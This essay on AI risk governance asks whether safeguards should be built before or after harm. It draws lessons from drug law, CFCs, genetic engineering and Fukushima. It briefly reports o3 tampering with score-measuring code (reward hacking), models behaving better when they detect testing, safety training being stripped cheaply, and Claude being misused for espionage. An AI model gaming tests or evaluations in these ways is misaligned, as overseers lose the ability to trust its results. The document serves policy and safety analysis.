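These biases are a reason to distrust a clean record, but they don't show that a hidden danger is large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom *Pitfalls* quotes, argue that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a problem for anyone who claims to know the odds, high or low. *Pitfalls* concludes that governments should first make companies produce better evidence.

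### What incident counts can show

People who think safeguards arrive too late often point to the growing number of AI incidents. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Wray, who runs an AI governance advisory firm, complains that safety too often becomes urgent only after something has gone wrong.

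A 55% increase in a year is good evidence that AI incidents will continue. The individual reports can also help designers, because ten similar accidents may reveal a weakness that one would not.

The yearly incident totals don't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, but rose by about 29% if they used it only 20% more. The total may also have risen because journalists and researchers were looking harder for incidents. An embarrassing chatbot reply and a fatal accident each count as one incident, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

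The totals also can't show whether safeguards came too late, because that would require working out the delay for each harm. A risk that has never caused an incident, a danger that a good safeguard has prevented, and a harmless technology all add nothing to the count, so the count can't be used to tell them apart.

### Can people oversee AI agents by reacting?

AI agents make it harder to wait for a problem and then step in. They carry out long tasks with little supervision, so an agent may take hundreds more actions after a mistake before a person notices it.

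Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this limit is structural and that more diligent supervisors could not overcome it. They imagine the head of a research group who uses an agent to sort her work emails, write routine replies and arrange meetings. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only reviews its overall behaviour now and then, she may not notice a harm building up across many small actions until it is too late to prevent it.

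For example, the agent might answer 20 questions from different people about her group's work. No single reply would reveal anything important, but a rival who collected them could work out an unpublished result. She would have seen nothing wrong in any one email, and a monthly summary would arrive after the leak.

Baum and colleagues conclude that she should do more of her supervising in advance, by giving the agent rules, limits and values, along with conditions under which it must stop and ask her. With a human assistant she could leave much of this unsaid, because people pick up expectations from their training and from talking to colleagues. She can't rely on an agent to do that, so she has to spell those expectations out.

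A defender of reactive oversight can reply that the person overseeing an agent has other options besides checking everything or reading a summary. She could let the agent arrange meetings freely but approve every message to a journalist, and software could screen the rest much faster than she could. Many mistakes, such as booking the wrong room, are also easy to undo, so there is little point in trying to anticipate all of them.

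The reply also applies to the proposed rules. Her first set can cover only the problems she thought of, so she will have to correct it as she learns from mistakes. Baum and colleagues accept most of this. They describe the two kinds of oversight as complements, and their proposal includes both the conditions for stopping and a review after each task, when she revises the rules. Their argument is therefore against relying on reaction alone, and it applies mainly where a harm builds up unnoticed and she can't reverse it. Even selective checking requires someone to decide beforehand which actions to check closely.

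Two experiments with a vending machine show how a correction can work in one place and fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small machine in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight, including a second AI agent as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two trials are not much evidence, but Anthropic had improved the system after seeing how its own staff exploited it, and another group still found ways to exploit it.

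### Known problems and new ones

Safeguards designed in advance can also be limited to familiar cases. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was meant to prevent harm before it happened. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable and that everyone involved has a well-defined role. Its drafters anticipated harms from the systems they knew, before agents became common.

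So the difficulty of covering unfamiliar cases is not a reason to prefer every anticipatory safeguard to every reactive one. The stronger objection to waiting is still that it leaves no safeguard against the first cases of misuse, which an anticipatory one has at least some chance of stopping.

Safeguards built after misuse usually also stop close variants of a known attack, since one example was enough to block the large majority of them. Against new methods of doing a familiar harm, results range from almost complete protection to almost none, and determined attackers will push them toward the lower end. These safeguards are unlikely to stop a new kind of harm, because a safeguard designed for something else would help only by luck or because its designers had made it unusually general.

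## How much of a new AI risk can be foreseen?

If safeguards built after misuse are unlikely to stop a new kind of harm, the obvious alternative is to build them earlier. People who defend waiting reply that anyone who designs a safeguard in advance has to guess what it will need to stop. They make three independent arguments: nobody can list dangers that nobody has thought of, rules based on a wrong guess do harm and are hard to remove, and people learn how to make a technology safe largely by using it.

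### Dangers that no list contains

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several methods that older industries use to find possible accidents that have never happened. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a plant part by part, using prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to ask what would happen if something departed from the plan. For example, asking what would happen with "no flow" in a cooling pipe might lead them to realize that a tank could overheat, which nobody had considered.

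This works well for a plant because it has a limited number of parts that behave in known ways. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such methods are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which are complex and can do so many things. Users may ask a chatbot for anything from a recipe to a computer virus, and no engineer can go through every possible request.

Developers can also consult existing lists of AI risks, but a list can look complete when it isn't. Many databases of past AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent cases that attracted publicity, and they can't contain anything that hasn't happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover how people will use it less systematically. For example, a model that only answers questions poses different dangers once someone connects it to their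 email and bank account.

Developers also miss simple dangers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two examples. Microsoft's Bing Chat misbehaved during long conversations, and its developers had apparently not expected users to send more than a handful of messages. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

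A more careful team could have sent a few more messages or asked for a picture of a medieval king, so the two failures are at least as much evidence of hurried testing as of unforeseeable danger. Nobody can list unknown dangers, by definition, but that does not settle how many dangers are unknown and how many are merely neglected.

### Rules that guess wrong

The second argument is that turning guesses about future risks into rules can misdirect safety work. Amodei supports it with the experience of his own company, Anthropic, which has a voluntary policy that sets out the safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. He writes that if the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says that this has happened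 several times.

The 95% figure looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, and outsiders can't easily check it. His account is more believable because he admits a weakness in his own company's planning, but a company that might face binding rules also has a reason to stress how badly such rules can go wrong.

Anthropic can rewrite its policy when it notices a mistake. A legislature would usually take much longer, and companies would have to follow the mistaken rule in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that classifies all AI in insurance as high-risk. It would cover both a system that decides whether to pay a claim and one that only turns a scanned claim form into text. Regulating the second system would add compliance costs for very little gain in safety. They add that AI will create tasks nobody has imagined yet, and an early law may put those tasks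 in the wrong category.

Anthropic backed disclosure before binding limits. It supported disclosure laws in California and New York in 2025, and another in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei says developers should have to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Lawmakers need to know much less to write such a rule than to write one about a particular weapon. The disclosures would give them evidence about whichever danger appeared first, and they could then pass a law aimed precisely at it.

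He changed his mind because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which led him to believe that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules and thought officials were already at least a year late. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

His change of mind shows a limit of starting with transparency. Disclosure can help officials detect a danger sooner, but they still have to decide on a response and carry it out. If they learn of a danger a year earlier and take three years to pass a law, the delay is still at least three years. To gain more from disclosure, they would have to prepare the next step before the evidence arrived, which again means guessing what the evidence will show.

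Amodei's account also contains evidence that risks can be partly foreseen. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already knew that future AI might help people produce biological weapons or misbehave in dangerous ways itself. The company did not know exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law that covered only those two dangers would have missed the cybersecurity problem that changed his mind. But other people had been predicting automated hacking for years, so better-informed lawmakers could have included it.

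### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, which means being able to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. Wildavsky thought anticipation made sense for dangers that people can predict well. He preferred resilience when people know little, because otherwise they will spend resources on dangers that never arrive and have less left for the ones that do. He also objected to demands that people prove something safe before anyone tries it, since trying it may be the only way to learn whether it is safe.

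For example, a town beside a river could spend its whole safety budget on a flood wall, or train a rescue team and keep some money in reserve. If the river is certain to flood, the wall is probably better. If the next emergency could just as easily be a fire or a chemical spill, the team and the reserve are better because they would help with any of the three.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this idea to AI. They agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that assessing risks before a technology is in use works poorly for AI, because people cannot learn enough about the risks by then. The resilience they recommend still includes steps taken in advance to limit the damage from an accident or attack, such as setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report harmful events and protecting whistleblowers. They also want people who defend against attacks, such as software developers,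 to use AI. They argue that these measures will help however AI develops.

Some of their other proposals are more controversial. They favour competition between developers, including the open release of models, so that society doesn't depend on a few suppliers. If many products use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. They accept that open release might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

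Regulators have sometimes learned lessons from an accident that also apply to other accidents. In 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Because a circuit breaker responds to the price movement, it can work even if the next crash has a different cause.

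Trial and error works only if people survive the error and somebody notices and records it. With AI, these conditions may not always hold. Bostrom objects to relying on trial and error for existential risks because people might not survive the error. Surprisingly little is reportedly known about how people actually misuse AI, so many of the trials may be producing no lessons.

Their argument also depends on how fast AI spreads. They expect its largest effects to take decades, partly because hospitals and other organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave plenty of time to learn. But a criminal who wants to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. They reply that tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use them to fix the flaws. Amodei sees AI's ability to find these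 flaws as a serious risk to banks and infrastructure. Both could be right if defenders benefit in the long run while organisations that are slow to install the fixes remain exposed.

### Predictions from 2016 and 2018

All three arguments depend on the assumption that people are bad at predicting AI risks. Two well-known papers, both co-written by Amodei, offer a way to check this because they predate chatbots like ChatGPT. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes how AI systems might cause accidents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examines deliberate misuse. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so the period it covers ended in early 2023.

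In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues predicted that *reward hacking* would probably become more common as AI agents and their surroundings grew more complex. Reward hacking happens when a system trained to earn a reward finds a way to get it without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The prediction came true about nine years later, in a much more capable kind of system than the robot. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the code that measured its score.

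They also warned that a system can fail without any sign of trouble when real conditions differ from its training data, such as by giving a confident but wrong medical diagnosis. By 2021 there was a clear case involving a tool that the software company Epic had built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Old records included that information, but it couldn't help warn a doctor who had not yet spotted the illness.

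The 2018 predictions about impersonation were largely accurate. Brundage and colleagues, who looked five years ahead, expected criminals to imitate people's voices and thought chatbots might eventually pose as someone else in a video chat. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes reported that fraudsters had used an imitation of an executive's voice to obtain about €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024, about a year after the five-year period ended, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

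The paper also predicted realistic fake videos of political leaders making inflammatory remarks. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and seems to have fooled few people. The first widespread use of the technique was sexual rather than political. In late 2017, while the paper was being written, people began using face-swapping software to make pornographic videos, which spread widely online.

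Automated hacking took longer. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to find flaws in software and help criminals exploit them. In November 2025, almost three years after the five-year period their report covered, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

The least successful of these predictions was that one person could launch an attack with many armed drones that flew themselves. There is no well-known case of this. Drones have since become a central weapon in the war in Ukraine, but armies use them there, mostly with human pilots.

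This is a better record than you would expect if AI risks were unforeseeable. But a prediction that something is "likely to become more common" has no deadline, which makes it easier to get right. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent misuses they had not foreseen. The two papers are also famous partly because so much of what they described happened, so a fair test would include forgotten predictions from the same years.

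The early papers also left out an important risk. The 2018 scenarios include hackers, robots and propaganda, but in none of them does a novice ask a general-purpose assistant for help with a biological weapon. By 2025 developers were adding safeguards against this. The 2016 paper described systems that only make recommendations as having fairly limited potential for harm, and treated systems that act on their own as the greater danger. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon only produces text, yet it has become one of the industry's main concerns.

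Researchers have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes that recent results on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A company that schedules its safeguards by the median forecast would therefore tend to finish them too late.

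Better test scores don't always mean that harm will follow soon. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test-takers on the American bar exam, but that this is very little evidence that it could practise law. Experts can also expect misuse too early. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues cited a survey of Black Hat security conference attendees in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. They found no publicly documented case of this, although they noted that investigators would struggle to tell whether AI had helped write a fraudulent email.

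### Safeguards that need less foresight

In most of these examples, people foresaw the general kind of harm years ahead but were unsure when it would come, who would suffer and which system would cause it. This uncertainty makes it hard to design a precise safeguard in advance, but it matters much less for safeguards that don't depend on those details.

A *risk-specific safeguard* addresses one named danger, while a *general safeguard* works even if nobody foresaw the danger. Most safeguards fall between the two. The table starts with the safeguard that needs the most foresight.

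| Safeguard | What its designers must know in advance |
|---|---|
| A filter for one misuse | What the misuse looks like in a request or an answer |
| A capability threshold | Which ability would be dangerous, and how to test for it |
| Staged access | Roughly how many users, and how much time, it takes for problems to appear |
| Logging | Which records would help someone recognise or explain a problem |
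| The ability to withdraw a model | Almost nothing about the danger itself |

A filter for bomb-making instructions may catch new ways of asking for them, but it won't stop someone from using the same model to defraud pensioners.

A capability threshold covers more cases because the developer doesn't have to predict who would misuse the model or what they would type. The developer names an ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and adds protections once tests show that a model has it or might have it. But the developer does have to pick the right ability. A company that tests for biology and hacking skills may learn nothing about how well a model can manipulate people.

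Even a correct result from the test can soon become out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* notes that people can retrain a model after its release, and that researchers have shown that removing its safety training can cost as little as $200. People can also connect the model to tools and other software, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI found could bring out dangerous abilities such as deception. A model that was below the threshold when tested may therefore be above it a month later, even though nobody has changed its original training.

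The Centre for Future Generations concludes that governments should act before developers build a dangerous model, partly because a thief could steal a model that its developer had decided never to release. It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop. Governments would then no longer rely on a late test, but they would need even more foresight, because they would have to judge systems that don't exist yet. They could make this easier by banning a broad type of system, such as agents that make long-term plans, but that would also ban harmless ones.

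With staged access, a developer doesn't need to name the danger, but rare problems may not appear while the group of users is small. Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse a model in a new and dangerous way. A random group of 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 has about a 10% chance. If the developer picks people it trusts for the first group, the chance is probably lower.

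Logging means keeping records of what users asked and what the model did. It doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it can help investigators detect unexpected harms sooner, because they can search old records for something they have only just learned to look for. But if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, they will have no record of a fraud discovered three months after it happened. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also mean storing many private conversations that someone could steal.

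The ability to withdraw a model requires the least foresight. If a company can switch a model off for everyone, it can stop any harm that depends on continued access, including harm nobody foresaw. Someone still has to notice the problem, and managers have to be willing to lose the income. The company should also plan for customers who depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to sort emergency calls, switching it off without a replacement could hurt more people than leaving it on. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI safeguards are too new to have a record of working in real conditions, so a company would be wise to practise withdrawing a model before it has to.

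A company could have all of these general safeguards and still fail to prevent some serious harms. Someone might get the help they need from a model months before using it, and withdrawing the model by then would make no difference. The company also cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Other harms could build up without leaving any suspicious records. If a million pupils gradually stopped learning to write because a chatbot did their homework, each conversation in the logs would look like an ordinary request for help with an essay.

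Safeguards outside the AI company, such as screening DNA orders, can cover some of these gaps. Ziosi and colleagues describe fishbone analysis, in which people start from a bad outcome and work backwards to its possible causes. A hospital that starts from a power cut will probably buy a generator, which will run whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack on the grid caused the power cut.

This approach requires people to know what they want to protect, which is often easier than predicting what AI will do. It works less well when the harm comes from many parties reacting to one another, as when each company cuts its testing short because it expects its rivals to do the same. In such cases, there may be no single cause to work back to and no safeguard, like a generator, that anyone could buy.

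## What do drugs, chemicals, genetic engineering and nuclear power show?

Long before AI, governments had to choose between acting early and waiting, and historians and economists can now say what harm some of those choices did. The four cases below are a drug law that followed a mass poisoning, a treaty that began with a prediction, laboratory rules that scientists later relaxed, and a nuclear shutdown that itself seems to have caused deaths.

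### Drugs

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. Officials had wanted to change this for years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put together an exhibition of harmful products that were all legal. But the bill to replace the old law spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's own history.

That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, as a liquid. Patients had already taken it safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them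 children with sore throats.

Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could cause kidney failure, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was deadly. The danger was therefore neglected rather than new, although the company's owner said that nobody there could have foreseen what happened.

The first bottles left the factory in early September. Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11, about five weeks later, and the FDA learned of them on October 14. The company had already sent telegrams asking for the bottles back, but it had not said that the medicine could kill. The FDA made it send a stronger warning and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They checked thousands of sales slips and questioned about 200 salesmen. One inspector found an unbroken and still dangerous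 bottle in an alley where a customer had thrown it.

They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. More than 100 patients died before the search could reach them, but at the same number of deaths per gallon, the whole batch could have killed roughly 4,000 people.

The seizure was also legal only by luck. The FDA could seize the medicine because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. Ballentine notes that if the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Regulators can withdraw a product in an emergency only if lawmakers have already given them the power to do so.

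President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how this changed the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

The 1938 law later helped guard against birth defects, a different kind of harm from solvent poisoning. In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. The law let the company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept sending it back for better evidence. In early 1961 she read that the drug could damage patients' nerves, and she asked whether it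 might also harm a fetus. That November a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors in what it called trials. Ballentine credits the 1938 law for the difference. She was writing for the FDA's own magazine, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out, but the law gave Kelsey a reason to keep asking. It worked because it required evidence of safety without specifying what might go wrong, whereas a rule aimed only at toxic solvents would have been useless here.

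The thalidomide disaster then helped another stalled bill pass. Senator Estes Kefauver had started with an investigation of drug prices, but the 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the second requirement had little to do with the disaster. In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster led Congress to pass a bill that already existed. Having a bill ready made the decision quicker, but it also meant that the new law did not necessarily match the harm that prompted it.

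Stricter approval also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients lost more from the amendments than they gained. His critics pointed out that the number had started falling before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

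William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients often got new drugs years earlier, a delay he called the "drug lag". Britain approved practolol, a heart medicine, but the United States did not. The drug turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The lag therefore protected some American patients but deprived others of drugs that would have helped them.

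A 1992 change in US drug approval gives better evidence about the harm from delay. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of patients' lives, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken away at most about 56,000. Slow approval had therefore been shortening patients' lives, and much of the improvement came from hiring people to do the same checks sooner.

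In another 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a deadline without enough reviewers may only shift harm from patients waiting for a drug to those taking it.

The drug cases support a general duty to look for harm before releasing an AI system. They also show that people harmed by slow reviews are harder to identify than people harmed by unsafe drugs. The parents of a poisoned child know what happened, but a patient who dies while a useful drug is under review may never learn that it existed.

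The comparison is weaker for testing. A drug has a stated dose and use, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. An AI model has a huge range of uses, and its developer may change it every few months. A patient also takes most of the risk of a new drug, whereas someone who uses a model to plan an attack puts other people at risk. Finally, the inspectors could bring back bottles because each one was in a single place, whereas a model that anyone can copy may be in many places at once.

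### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs were popular partly because they were stable. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability would let the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where strong sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs, so the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

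The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years later. This anticipatory safeguard was fairly cheap because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. But companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

The science had also become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%, after chemists revised their measurements of several reactions. People who had wanted to wait for better evidence could reasonably have thought they were right.

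In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station was about a third lower in spring than in earlier decades. None of the models had predicted this. They had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica, and these reactions help chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as likely errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The British team had a simpler instrument and a record that went back to the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Their predecessors had started the record for general scientific reasons, and like the logs in the previous section, it proved useful for a danger they had not foreseen.

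In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Negotiations had begun before the ozone hole became public, and scientists completed the measurements that clearly tied it to chlorine only around the time of the signing. The negotiators therefore acted partly on a visible loss of ozone and partly on an explanation scientists were still testing. The treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments soon tightened it. In 1992, rich countries agreed to stop almost all CFC production by 1996.

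The treaty came 13 years after the prediction. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage continues long after production stops. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066. But the treaty still prevented most of the harm. In a simulation published in 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that unchecked CFC growth would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

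People on both sides of the argument about foresight can use this history. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause a decade before anyone saw the damage. But no one predicted where the damage would be worst, and official estimates of it were falling just before it was discovered. The prediction was good enough because stopping the release of the gas worked wherever the damage occurred.

Researchers can give similar plausible warnings about AI, describing how a harm might come about before they have seen it. The politics are harder, though. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the replacements, whereas AI developers have no equally useful substitute for a more capable model. Everyone could measure ozone in the same units, but no single measurement shows how much danger AI has added to the world. AI can also become more dangerous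 during negotiations, while CFCs' capacity to destroy ozone did not grow.

### Genetic engineering

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried about their own experiments. Their usual bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut, and a few researchers planned to give it genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. If such a bacterium escaped and spread, it might carry those genes into people. Nobody had fallen ill, and nobody knew how likely such an accident was.

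That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. These included adding tumour virus DNA to bacteria and making bacteria resistant to antibiotics in ways not found in nature. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

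Scientists then tested the fears and found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. In one experiment, published in 1979, researchers in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1979 and again over the next few years.

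The precautions did slow some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a secure enough laboratory. A rival group at the company Genentech built the gene from synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, only eight years after the moratorium letter, so the precautions do not seem to have set the field back much.

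Several features made these rules easy to relax. The NIH could revise them without asking Congress, which considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The rules had levels, so officials could move an experiment down a level without abandoning the whole system. Most importantly, scientists could safely test whether the main fear was justified, in the kind of laboratory the rules required.

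Other precautions in genetic engineering have been harder to undo. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, while farmers elsewhere planted them widely. The dispute involved food, trade and distrust of large companies as well as safety, so more laboratory results were unlikely to settle it on their own.

AI developers have borrowed the idea of levels. Anthropic, for example, loosely modelled its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels. A company can apply stronger safeguards to a more dangerous model and relax them if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. But the evidence for relaxing them may be less reliable than the evidence from mice, since some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result.

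The other big difference is money. In 1974 most relevant scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach now that many scientists have commercial interests. AI companies raise billions of dollars on the promise of better models, so a company that pauses has much more to lose than those scientists did.

We also can't conclude from Asilomar that a voluntary pause would prevent a catastrophe, because the feared catastrophe was probably never likely. Asilomar is better evidence of the burden of a false alarm, which in this case was a short pause and a few years of inconvenience. Most people would accept that for protection against a danger that had looked serious.

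### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, although the plant's design allowed for only about six. Managers asked for more study instead of building new defences, and the 2011 tsunami was about as high as the engineers had calculated.

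Japan then became much stricter. As *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* explains, reactors across the country shut down for inspections and could restart only after they met new safety standards. By February 2018, five were running and 28 were still closed. Utilities burned more fossil fuel in the meantime, and electricity became more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how this affected people's health. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, which let the economists separate the effect of price from other nationwide changes. They found that people used less electricity where it became more expensive, and that more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

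The economists estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities. They compared this with 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima and about 130 future cancer deaths that another study projected from the radiation. Those two figures total about 1,360, slightly more than the economists' estimate, but the 21 cities contained only 28% of Japan's population. The economists therefore concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. A later version of their abstract keeps the finding about cold weather but omits this comparison.

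There were good reasons to drop it. The projection of 130 cancer deaths is disputed, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Fukushima Death Toll Projections Based on Junk Science* calls the study behind it "worse than useless". If the true number is lower, the economists' conclusion becomes stronger. But most of the deaths that the comparison attributes to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Many of those who died were frail or elderly people whom officials had hurriedly moved out of hospitals and care homes. Counting the evacuation deaths against the accident mixes the harm from the danger with the harm from the response.

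It also compares the shutdown with the harm from the 2011 accident, which closing reactors in 2012 couldn't prevent. To judge the shutdown, the government would have had to compare the extra deaths in cold homes with the deaths from any further accidents that the shutdown prevented. Those accident deaths are hard to estimate, but the inspections and new standards were meant to prevent them.

In addition to the price changes, the government asked everyone to use less electricity, and in summer 2011 it required large customers in two regions to cut their peak use by 15%. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) found that these campaigns significantly increased deaths, mainly on extremely hot days when people used less air conditioning. They found that extreme temperatures had a larger effect on deaths where savings targets were higher, and that non-financial incentives explained most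 of the drop in electricity use.

This casts some doubt on the claim that higher prices caused the harm, at least in summer. It also suggests that the government could have saved some lives without restarting a reactor, for instance by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. But the campaigns were a response to an electricity shortage caused in large part by the reactor closures. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that the shutdown caused deaths. Neither includes the harm from the additional air pollution.

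Japan's shutdown was a reactive safeguard in the terms used here, despite the title of the 2019 paper. Officials imposed it after a disaster, when the public was frightened and the harm from a second accident was easy to imagine. They had been too lax beforehand and may have been too strict afterwards, so waiting for harm does not guarantee a measured response.

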